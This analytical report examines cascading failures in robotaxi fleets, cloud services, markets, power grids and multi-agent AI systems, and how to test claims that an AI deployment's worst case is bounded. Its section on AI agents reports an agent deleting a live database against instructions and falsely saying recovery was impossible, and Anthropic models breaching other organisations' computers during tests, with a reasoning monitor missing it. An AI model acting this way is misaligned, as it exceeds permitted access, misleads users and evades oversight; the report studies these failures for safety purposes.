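Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals until about 5 p.m. If so, it acted within an hour. But according to the city's records, firefighters met a stopped car at 2:20 and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3. One blocked street is weak evidence of a fleet-wide problem, since the city gets several such reports on a normal Saturday, but Waymo also knew that its own facilities and a large part of the city had lost power. That should have been enough to start taking cars off the road, especially as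 a suspension takes hours to have its full effect.

Waymo has since made two changes to address the backlog. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark an area as having a blackout so that cars there send fewer requests. In the help-desk example, this is like cutting the 300 requests an hour to below 100, which is cheaper than hiring three times as many people. It works only for the kind of emergency that Waymo has prepared for. An earthquake could block roads and disable the mobile network as well as causing dark signals, and a shorter queue doesn't help a car that can't reach a remote worker.

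The change also removes some human checking. It is unclear how much this reduces safety, because the checkers make mistakes too. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote worker.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that called for new rules. San Francisco asked for compulsory emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. The city has the better case, since a larger fleet sends more requests in the same blackout, and once a help desk reaches its limit, every extra request adds to the backlog. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San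 Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Cummings wants companies to have backup remote staff for large failures, and Koopman wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The department may also limit the size of a fleet when safety requires it. These rules deal with the hotline delays. The department's summary mentions qualifications, permits and training for the remote workers who respond to the cars, but no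 minimum capacity for a surge in requests.

### Other fleets that stopped

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan, some in traffic lanes on elevated roads. The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure" and that an officer said it had affected at least 100 cars. Other vehicles ran into the back of some of the stopped cars, but nobody was hurt. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that one passenger's 20-minute journey took nearly two hours and that repeated calls to customer service went unanswered.

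No blackout or other outside event appears to have set this off. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives the communication failure as the cause and adds that the lost connection triggered a rule to stop in place. Baidu had not published an explanation by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Even without that explanation, a common cause fits the evidence much better than a cascade, because cars on different sides of a city can't have blocked one another within minutes.

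The failure did spread through a logical dependence, in which the link was a regulator's decision. A few weeks later, Beijing suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide, so companies with no part in the incident could not add cars or expand to new cities (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Authorisations resumed in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and Baidu's cars returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August.

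China has also drafted a compulsory national standard for automated driving. 凤凰网 reports that a car would have to use its own equipment to reach a reasonable outcome when communications are unstable or remote help fails. That would reduce the dependence on outside support that probably stopped the fleet in Wuhan. A similar rule would have covered the waiting cars in San Francisco too.

Waymo had two smaller incidents in San Francisco later in 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July, cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Stopped cars had already worsened congestion in December, so both halves of a feedback loop exist, although there is no evidence that the loop has ever grown without limit.

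On 18 November, a storm flooded some streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* says that Waymo tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 a.m. It lists two stopped cars, while *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) mentions several that caused traffic jams. Having fewer cars on the road must have limited how many could get stuck, which supports Koopman's advice. But flooding on a few streets is easier to handle than a blackout across nearly a third of the city.

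### A cloud provider's automation

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, suffered a long cascade of failures on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find the database by looking up its addresses in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS had automated the upkeep of these addresses, with one program regularly writing a new plan for them and three copies of another program, in separate locations, applying the plans.

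Shortly before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, one of the three copies was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it applied that plan, a faster copy had applied a much newer one, which the slow copy overwrote. The faster copy then ran its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database in the Northern Virginia region. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the copies could repair.

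AWS had installed three copies so that updates would continue if one failed. The problem arose while all three were working, from an interaction between two of them that could not have happened with a single copy. The beta-factor calculation used for backup generators would not have covered this, because it counts only units that stop working.

Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., and more than four-fifths of it came after they had repaired the original fault. The first obstacle was in EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2 keeps short-term leases on its physical machines, and these had been expiring while the database was unreachable. The software tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

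AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It is worse than the backlog at the imaginary help desk, which kept answering 100 requests an hour. The lease software made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted the machines that ran it. The engineers had no established procedure for this and took care not to make things worse.

New servers could then start, but a further backlog delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks tested some of them before they had a working connection. The checks marked healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. The extra work slowed the health checks, which led other automation to remove more capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off that automatic response and the connection errors stopped. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which shares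 out traffic among servers, can remove this way.

The outage was only partly contained. Virtual servers already in operation kept running, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them. But some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because a defect made the service look up their user accounts in Virginia. A company that had placed its Redshift system on another continent to avoid this kind of outage could still have been affected.

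The AWS customer support site moved to another region as planned, but it blocked legitimate users because a system that supplied account information was returning invalid answers. Designers had built the site to bypass that system when a request failed, but had not allowed for wrong replies. A backup for an AI system could fail in the same way if it takes over only when the AI stops responding.

The website DownDetector received more than 11 million reports of problems at over 2,500 companies during the AWS outage, according to Salina Post (2025). AWS does not mention AI among the causes, but AI services were affected. Android Central's *Massive AWS outage took down the internet for several hours* quotes the search company Perplexity blaming AWS for its outage.

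### One update on millions of computers

Android Central also cites Reuters, which described the AWS failure as the largest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. That outage began as a common-cause failure. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the software expected 21 inputs but received 20, so it tried to read memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

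CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. That was under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the crashed computers belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Sending the update to a small group of customers first would have limited the damage, and CrowdStrike adopted staged releases afterwards. Isolating the computers from one another would not have helped, because the fault did not spread between them.

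Technicians had to restart many of the computers by hand and delete the faulty file, so spare computing power could not speed up the recovery. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, far more than its rivals, partly because the outage set off a separate overload in its crew-assignment software, which could not keep up with the number of changes. The fault in the update was an ordinary programming error, and no AI decision played a part.

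### Outages that involve AI agents

Operators have publicly linked few outages to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2025, the software company Replit acknowledged that its coding agent had deleted a customer's live database. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to make no changes. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. The loss did not spread beyond that customer's project, and Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

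A second case is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because an engineer had broader access permissions than they should have had, and that the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region. Both accounts can be true, because the deletion required both the permissions and the agent's use of them.

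Both of these outages stayed small because little else depended on what the agents deleted. An agent with the same permissions on the DynamoDB address records could have caused much the same cascade as the clash between the two programs. Companies have used such agents widely for only a few years, so the lack of a larger case is weak evidence that one is unlikely.

### Two failures on the stock market

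On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. According to a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm, a technician had copied new trading software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new software's orders accidentally activated it. The old function kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer detect when earlier ones had been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

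Knight's staff then tried to stop the failure by removing the new software from the seven servers that had it. This activated the old function on those servers too, so the failure spread within the firm.

The damage outside the firm was limited. Knight's orders moved the prices of many shares, but other traders mostly gained from its mistakes, and their reactions did not make its software send more orders. Luck also helped contain the damage, as did the roughly $400 million that investors put into Knight within days. If Knight had been unable to pay for its trades, some of the loss would have passed to others.

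In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading programs affected each other. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large fund used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

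In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The exchange disputed how much the fund's sale was to blame.

Neither case involved AI in the current sense, since the programs followed fixed rules. According to the joint report, many individual shares kept falling while the futures price recovered, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their levels minutes earlier. Many trading firms had set their own systems to pause when prices moved sharply, which protected each firm. But while the exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, the firms' separate pauses removed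 buyers from a market that was still open, leaving almost no one to buy what others were still trying to sell.

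## Experiments with AI grid controllers and groups of AI agents

Researchers can repeat the same scenario hundreds of times with a simulated grid or a group of AI agents and change one part, whereas nobody can rerun the flash crash with one trading program removed. As with the simulations of coupled networks, the results are better evidence of what makes a failure spread than of how often one would spread.

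### Programs that run a simulated grid

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which a program operates a simulated transmission grid. The first, in 2019, used a grid with 14 nodes, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which uses a grid with 118 nodes, 186 lines and 62 generators.

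At each five-minute step, the program receives the loading of each line, the state of the generators, a one-hour forecast and the dates of planned outages. It can switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation, change the output of power stations, cut wind and solar output, or use storage. A line trips if it stays overloaded for more than three steps in a row, or at once if it carries more than twice its limit. A simulated opponent also disconnects lines without warning, for about two hours at a time, and is more likely to target heavily loaded ones.

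A run lasts a simulated week. It ends early if the simulator can't find a workable flow of power, which represents a blackout, or if the generators can't carry out the program's commands.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a controller that proposes actions, simulates the effect of each over the next ten minutes and carries out the best one. It has no learned decision rule. They ran it on 764 scenarios, then repeated the scenarios with parts of the controller removed. One part, OptimCVXPY, is an existing program that calculates adjustments to generation and storage.

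| Controller | Weeks completed, out of 764 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 92% |
| Full controller, without opening lines to prevent attacks | 679 | 89% |
| Full controller, without OptimCVXPY | 631 | 83% |
| No action | 152 | 20% |
| Reconnecting lines only | 92 | 12% |
| OptimCVXPY only | 70 | 9% |

Automated control greatly reduced the number of blackouts. Without it, four in five runs failed. The controller did about as well in the competition's final test, completing 189 of 208 weeks.

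OptimCVXPY did worse than no action when it ran the grid alone, yet removing it made the full controller's result 75 weeks worse. The full controller simulates OptimCVXPY's proposals before acting on them and rejects the bad ones. It also has other tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that check. But an engineer who had tested OptimCVXPY only by itself would have misjudged its effect on the whole system.

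The controller also exploits a rule of the competition. The opponent cancels an attack if one of its possible targets in that region is already disconnected, so the controller deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region. This cut the number of attacks across all the runs from 2,378 to 62. A storm could still cause outages when a line is already disconnected, so 89 per cent is a better guide than 92 to how the controller copes with sudden outages. Even 89 per cent overstates how well it copes, because those runs had only about three attacks each, while the opponent's schedule allows for about 16 a week. There were probably fewer attacks because the controller still avoided reconnecting some lines after an attack.

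Learned controllers have produced mixed results. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) tested neural networks that represent the grid as a graph, and the best survived 96.7 per cent of runs it had not seen in training. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned agent completed 70.8 per cent of runs with one set of permitted actions and 89.0 per cent with another, which shows that survival depends heavily on the actions a designer allows. These percentages come from different set-ups and can't be used to rank the methods. Krame Kadurha and colleagues added learned parts to their controller and found no detectable benefit. One of these parts, which chose actions directly, performed worse after training than before.

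All of these results concern fairly slow failures. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller made 99 per cent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, but it could act only once every five minutes. The Iberian grid separated from France 24 seconds after the first transformer tripped. A controller could therefore score perfectly in this setting and still have no chance to stop such a collapse.

### Controllers with faulty data

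*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati et al., 2026) describes a controller trained to cut solar output, electric-car charging and heat-pump demand when a local grid exceeds its limits. The simulation covered a future year in 15-minute steps and used the layout of a real grid in northern Germany. The controller could measure and adjust only a tenth of the nodes.

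With an accurate model of the grid, the controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9 per cent. Adding random errors to its measurements made almost no difference. Hoppe and colleagues then trained a controller on a model in which the electrical properties of each line were wrong by a random amount, typically around 5 per cent. These errors reduced performance more than the measurement errors had, but the controller still removed most of the violations.

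These faults are milder than those in the blackout investigations. Small independent errors partly cancel out, whereas Croatia's model left out a whole component. Hoppe and colleagues also excluded any case with voltage below 0.8 or above 1.2 per unit, because protective equipment would normally deal with it. That is reasonable for a tool that manages everyday congestion, but protective equipment spread the failure in all four of the blackouts and grid separations described earlier, so the results do not show how the controller would affect a cascade.

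*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes a harsher test, which corrupts the data that the controller receives but leaves the simulated grid unchanged. In the random version, a reading drops to zero or changes by a random factor, and the error lasts half an hour on average. In the deliberate version, an attacker changes readings by up to 10 per cent, which is small enough to escape the usual checks. The test measures how often the controller chooses a different action and how long the grid survives.

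Designers can also correct the data before the controller uses them. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave a learned controller noisy demand data on a simplified grid. A statistical filter brought the controller's performance closer to what it achieved with the true data. The filter helped more when the noise was worse than in training.

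Researchers have also given language models grid operators' tasks. In an example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent simulates the loss of a line, finds that the voltage is too high at two nodes, lowers the generators' settings and confirms that this fixed the problem. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a group of agents that test each action in an isolated copy of the grid and can reverse it automatically.

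Trying an action on a copy first is a sensible safeguard, for the same reason it helped with OptimCVXPY. But the example in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* calculates the grid's state at a single moment, so the grid's condition can't worsen while the agent works. One successful repair also doesn't show how often an agent would choose a harmful action.

### Many devices following one price

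A car that charges when electricity is cheapest saves its owner money and typically adds 11 kilowatts (kW) to local demand. If all the cars in a neighbourhood respond to the same price, they may all start charging in the same hour. This is closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade, because the cars respond to a shared signal. The chargers in the studies below follow fixed rules or calculate the cheapest schedule, but AI programs that respond to the same price or forecast could create the same problem.

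*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) simulated a year of demand from 100 German households, half of them with an electric car that charges when the hourly wholesale price is low. Without the cars, demand in the busiest 1 per cent of hours averaged 143 kW. With them, the peak rose to about 600 kW, because every car at home charged at full power in the cheapest hours, and 50 cars charging at 11 kW draw 550 kW. After allowing for the extra electricity the cars use over the year, the increase was 260 per cent.

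This calculation assumes that charging doesn't affect the price, as did 34 of the 38 simulation studies that Hirth reviewed. But if half of such households across Germany had these cars, charging all 9.5 million cars in the cheapest hour would raise the price in that hour. When Hirth let the price respond, the cars spread their charging over more hours and the increase was only 5 per cent.

| Simulated case | Change in peak, price fixed | Change in peak, price responds |
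|---|---|---|
| Standard case | +260% | +5% |
| Charging at 22 kW | +549% | +8% |
| Charging at 5.5 kW | +102% | 0% |
| Cars plugged in only three days a week | +93% | −9% |
| Cars concentrated in a quarter of local grids | +260% | +78% |

The market price forms a feedback loop that counteracts the original disturbance, whereas the voltage loop in Spain amplified it. The price works much less well when the cars are concentrated in a few places, because a national price responds to national demand. A car that is harmless on an average street may contribute to an overload on a street where everybody has one, as a single data centre may among the many in Northern Virginia.

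The result also depends on retailers correctly predicting how their customers' cars will respond to the price, because they set it before the cars charge. Hirth, who also runs an electricity consultancy, assumes they do but mentions anecdotal evidence that they don't yet. The 5 per cent figure is therefore a forecast of what a well-functioning market could achieve.

*The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026), a companion paper on home batteries, finds the same pattern. If half of households own a battery, the peak rises by 83 per cent when the price is fixed and falls by 6 per cent when the price responds to demand. But the paper also explains how this feedback can fail to settle. If one hour is slightly cheaper, identical batteries all shift their charging to it. Once retailers expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive and the batteries all shift to another.

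Field trials confirm that the new peaks occur where prices don't respond quickly. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, report that cheaper off-peak charging created new and larger "shadow peaks". According to Hirth's summary, the trial involved 202 car owners in Alberta, in groups of ten that each shared an imaginary transformer. Off-peak rewards more than doubled the number of times a group exceeded its limit, while centrally managed charging halved it. Hirth also summarises a British trial with 708 home batteries, in which Lopez Garcia and colleagues found that demand peaked at 2 a.m., when the cheapest period began. That peak was about 40 per cent above the old evening peak.

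Random delays can remove such a peak. Hirth reviews a simulation of American grids in which Jones and colleagues found that cars raised the residential peak by 20 per cent when they started charging as soon as the expensive period ended, but lowered it by 5 per cent when they started at random times. Wu and colleagues simulated an Australian suburb in which every household had a car and waited for the cheap period to charge it. This overloaded 34 of 56 transformers, compared with five under a flat price, and staggering the starting times prevented the overloads.

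Starting devices at random times does not always prevent overloads. In Hein and colleagues' simulation of a rural German grid, electric cars and heat pumps that followed the price loaded a transformer to 253 per cent of its rating, and random starts reduced this only to 112 per cent. Random delays reduce the overlap between devices, but if average demand is too high, the grid also needs a limit on total power. In Utrecht, Brinkel and colleagues combined market prices with a charge that depended on the local transformer's load. Public charging points then overloaded the grid 21 per cent less often than they did without any control.

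Some remedies don't need a communication link. *Optimal demand response policies for inertial thermal loads under stochastic renewable sources* (2024) considers air conditioners that run on wind power when they can and use other power only when a home reaches its maximum temperature. If all the owners change that maximum at once, demand surges. Giving each thermostat a slightly different maximum avoids the surge and would still work during a network outage.

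### A faulty agent in a group

Language-model agents in a group pass one another messages, so one agent can build on another's error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of arranging such a group, including a chain, a parallel vote, a debate and a hierarchy. The agents used three sizes of the Qwen model and answered questions that required facts from several documents. Yu and colleagues gave false information either to one agent or to all the agents that received the shared input.

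Average accuracy across the six arrangements fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when one agent received false information, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. Most of these groups could therefore contain the error of one misinformed agent but had little protection when every agent was misinformed. The size of the drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the 14-billion-parameter model, shared false information cut accuracy from 38 to 8 per cent in a mesh of interlinked agents, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a group with a feedback step.

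Yu and colleagues also measured how each agent changes an error that passes through it, and put the results in a matrix W. They predict the effect on the final answer by adding up I + W + W² + …, the same kind of sum used for failures passing between two infrastructures. Here the sum always ends because each run has a fixed number of steps.

The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85. But their average error in the size of the effect was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly lower than the 0.25 to 0.26 of a method that ignored the wiring. A designer could use the predictions to compare arrangements, but not yet to state a limit on the harm.

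Yu and colleagues' method was more successful at finding where to make a repair. When they disabled some agents' functions, accuracy fell from about 32 to 17 per cent. Restoring the instructions of the one agent the method selected raised accuracy to about 31 per cent.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged the messages between AI agents without altering the agents themselves. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, such as fixing software and managing an online shop, using three models and three ways of arranging the agents. After a fault, a simple chain of agents completed 3.3 per cent of tasks and a group with a supervisor completed 3.2 per cent. A chain with a second route that carried the evidence directly to the final agent completed 53.0 per cent.

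Two features of the experiment exaggerate this difference. The second route carried a copy of the evidence from before the damage, so the fault could never reach it. The scoring was also strict, and Zhou and colleagues describe a run with a correct answer that counted as a failure because the required evidence was missing. Still, in matched trials, adding the second route rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5 per cent. When the same fault reached every route, the group could not recover the evidence.

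Checking the source again can make up for a lost reading, just as a second route can. In one set of 110 trials with website administration tasks, the agents lost a reading partway through. They later obtained another reading in 82 trials and succeeded in 74 of those. They failed in all 28 trials without a later reading.

Incomplete messages were harder to notice than missing ones. Among failures with full records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 76.2 per cent when part of a message had disappeared. When the final evidence message didn't arrive at all, every failure gave an immediate sign, because the next agent was waiting for the message. FirstEnergy's operators were not waiting for any particular alarm in 2003, so they could not tell from its absence that something was wrong.

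A checking step can limit the damage when agents work on separate parts of a task. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a group in which a single uncorrected error spoils the final result. Suppose each of ten agents independently makes an error 5 per cent of the time. Without a check, the group fails 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, of the time. If a coordinator catches four out of five errors, each agent's effective error rate falls to 1 per cent and the group's failure rate to just under 10 per cent. That is still almost twice the error rate of a single unchecked agent doing one part. The calculation also assumes that the coordinator doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the agents, which is doubtful if they all use the same model.

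*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also cites measured "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines one amplification factor as a ratio of failure rates and another by the extra work that coordination failures cause. The 17.2 can be a ratio of failure rates only if a single agent fails less than 6 per cent of the time, because a group can't fail more than 100 per cent of the time. It may instead measure extra work, in which case it does not mean that wrong answers are 17 times as common.

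Some groups of agents lose almost nothing when one agent fails. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents post their findings to a shared store and never wait for any particular agent. Seven working agents scored 19.4 per cent on a difficult search task, and adding an eighth that failed at every step left the score unchanged. However, the broken agent posted nothing, and one that posted plausible falsehoods would be a much harder test.

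Errors can also stay hidden for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. In one subset, misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with five for made-up facts. Like blackout investigations, the study covers only failures, so it can't show how many errors disappeared harmlessly.

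### Joining an AI system, a grid and a second infrastructure

None of these experiments combines an AI system, a physical grid model and a second infrastructure such as a telephone network. The L2RPN program always receives its data, even while the simulated grid is collapsing. Hirth connects cars to a local grid and an electricity market, but the market is represented by a price, so a power failure can't disable it. The groups of language-model agents exchange messages about documents, websites and software, with no physical equipment that could overheat or trip.

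Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how such a failure might unfold. An attacker alters a document that a grid operator's AI assistant relies on, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it. Other automated tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays recovery. Each step is plausible, but the paper is a qualitative literature review and doesn't measure how likely any step is.

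As a first test, researchers could take Korkali and colleagues' simulation of the Polish grid and its communication network, and replace the faultless control centre with a learned controller that makes realistic mistakes. They could then vary how many substations it controls and whether a substation shuts down or keeps running when it loses contact. The experiment would show at what error rate extra connections start to do more harm than good, even where substations can run on their own.

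## Testing claims that an AI deployment has a bounded worst case

When companies claim that an AI deployment has a bounded worst case, they usually give a reason why their system can't do much harm. Most of these reasons fall into six kinds. Each depends on a condition outside the system, so testing the claim means identifying that condition and asking for evidence about it.

| Reason given | What must be true outside the system | Evidence that would show it |
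|---|---|---|
| The AI only advises, and a person decides | The person has time, and a separate way to notice a wrong or missing recommendation | Trials with planted errors, under time pressure |
| It stops or disconnects when unsure | Other systems can manage without it, even if every copy stops at once | A drill or simulation in which the whole fleet stops |
| It is isolated | No link exists, including links nobody intended | Attempts to connect out from inside, repeated after every change |
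| Each unit is small | The units don't fail together, or the surroundings can absorb the total | A list of shared settings, added up by someone with data on every unit |
| People can take over by hand | Enough trained people are free when every site needs them | Unannounced drills with the AI switched off |
| It has run for years without serious harm | Conditions stay the same, and somebody would have noticed any harm | Experience counted in years of the whole system, and a search for missed incidents |

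### A person makes the decision

A program that gives advice but can't operate switches can't open the wrong one. A trained operator can reject bad advice, and in a control room the operator can first check the advice with a conventional power-flow calculation.

The advice may still concern serious risks. GridOptions, one of the first AI advisers in a transmission control room, helps operators manage congestion, which can cause cascading failures (Viebahn et al., 2025).

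The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, uses an advisory tool called Genie to review requests to take power stations and lines out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that Genie analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority. Khuhro works for OATI, which built Genie, so the account is not neutral.

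CAISO receives about 700 new requests a day, and analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing them, or some three and a half minutes on each. Suppose that Genie misses one dangerous request in 50, and that a reviewer working without it misses one in ten. If reviewers keep examining every request as carefully as before, and their mistakes are unrelated to Genie's, about one dangerous request in 500 gets past both. If they come to examine only the requests that Genie flags, at least one in 50 gets through. That may still be fewer than reviewers would miss alone, but it is about ten times as many as when they also check every request.

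*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns of this kind of reliance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and breakers.

In *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability*, Phipps describes a power-flow analysis that CAISO runs every five minutes to look for the next failure that would cause trouble. This could serve as a separate check and catch advice that would overload a line, but not if the grid model leaves out the relevant component, as Croatia's did in 2021.

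CAISO's staff tested Genie's four agents one at a time in 2025, before combining them, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Testing the agents separately is a good way to find out which ones produce fabricated output. To test the claim that a person makes the decisions, CAISO would also need to withhold Genie's warnings for some dangerous requests and count how many of those requests the reviewers catch.

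An AI tool that only advises operators can also be given control later. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, first used its AI tool, the Optimizer, to support operators' decisions. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, reports that operators were sceptical and hardly used it. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid put into operation a version that acts by itself. Any safety claim that relied on a person making the decision should have lapsed at that point.

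### Stopping when unsure

For a single machine, stopping is often the best action. Many serious accidents happen because a machine carries on when it should have stopped. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and a server on battery power is safe from a voltage dip.

Stopping a service harms the people who need it. In 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The trade publication CybersecAsia recounts that the operators halted the pipeline as a precaution while they checked whether the attack could reach its controls. This precaution stopped the fuel, even though nobody had tampered with the controls. The decision may well have been right, but anyone who treated a shutdown as harmless when estimating the worst case would have missed the main consequence.

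A claim that the worst case is bounded because the system can stop also needs figures for how many units could stop at once, how long they could stay stopped, and how long other people can do without them. In the 2010 flash crash on the American stock market, each trading firm could have said only how long its own pause might last, and the firms' separate pauses removed most of the buyers.

### Isolation

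If nothing can pass between a system and its surroundings, the cross ratio is zero and a failure has to stay inside the system. Isolation, if it is real, is the firmest basis for claiming a bounded worst case.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that were meant to be cut off from the internet. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released versions have, so outsiders' safety depended heavily on the isolation.

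In these cases, AI systems did make wrong decisions. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. The incidents are good reason to isolate AI systems, and equally good reason not to assume that a system is isolated because its designers meant it to be.

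The same outside partner had built all four test environments, so an analyst who counted them as independent barriers would have underestimated the chance that several would fail. Anthropic later checked whether its monitoring tools would have caught the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's mistaken premise that the surroundings were simulated, which made the model's actions seem harmless.

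Nambiar, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes CAISO's policy of using several layers of security, so that if one fails, others remain. Such a policy works, for CAISO or any other operator, to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons.

Testing for an open connection takes little effort. Before each run, an automatic check inside the environment can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it succeeds. Someone other than the environment's builder should design the check, and engineers should repeat it after every change.

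Keeping an AI's data inside a network does not contain the effects of its advice. Latitude Media reports that Genie runs entirely in OATI's data centres and that CAISO's data never leave the network. This protects against leaks, but Genie's recommendations still affect the grid when people act on them. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network. That works for an AI that only gives advice, but not for one that has to control equipment.

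### Many small units

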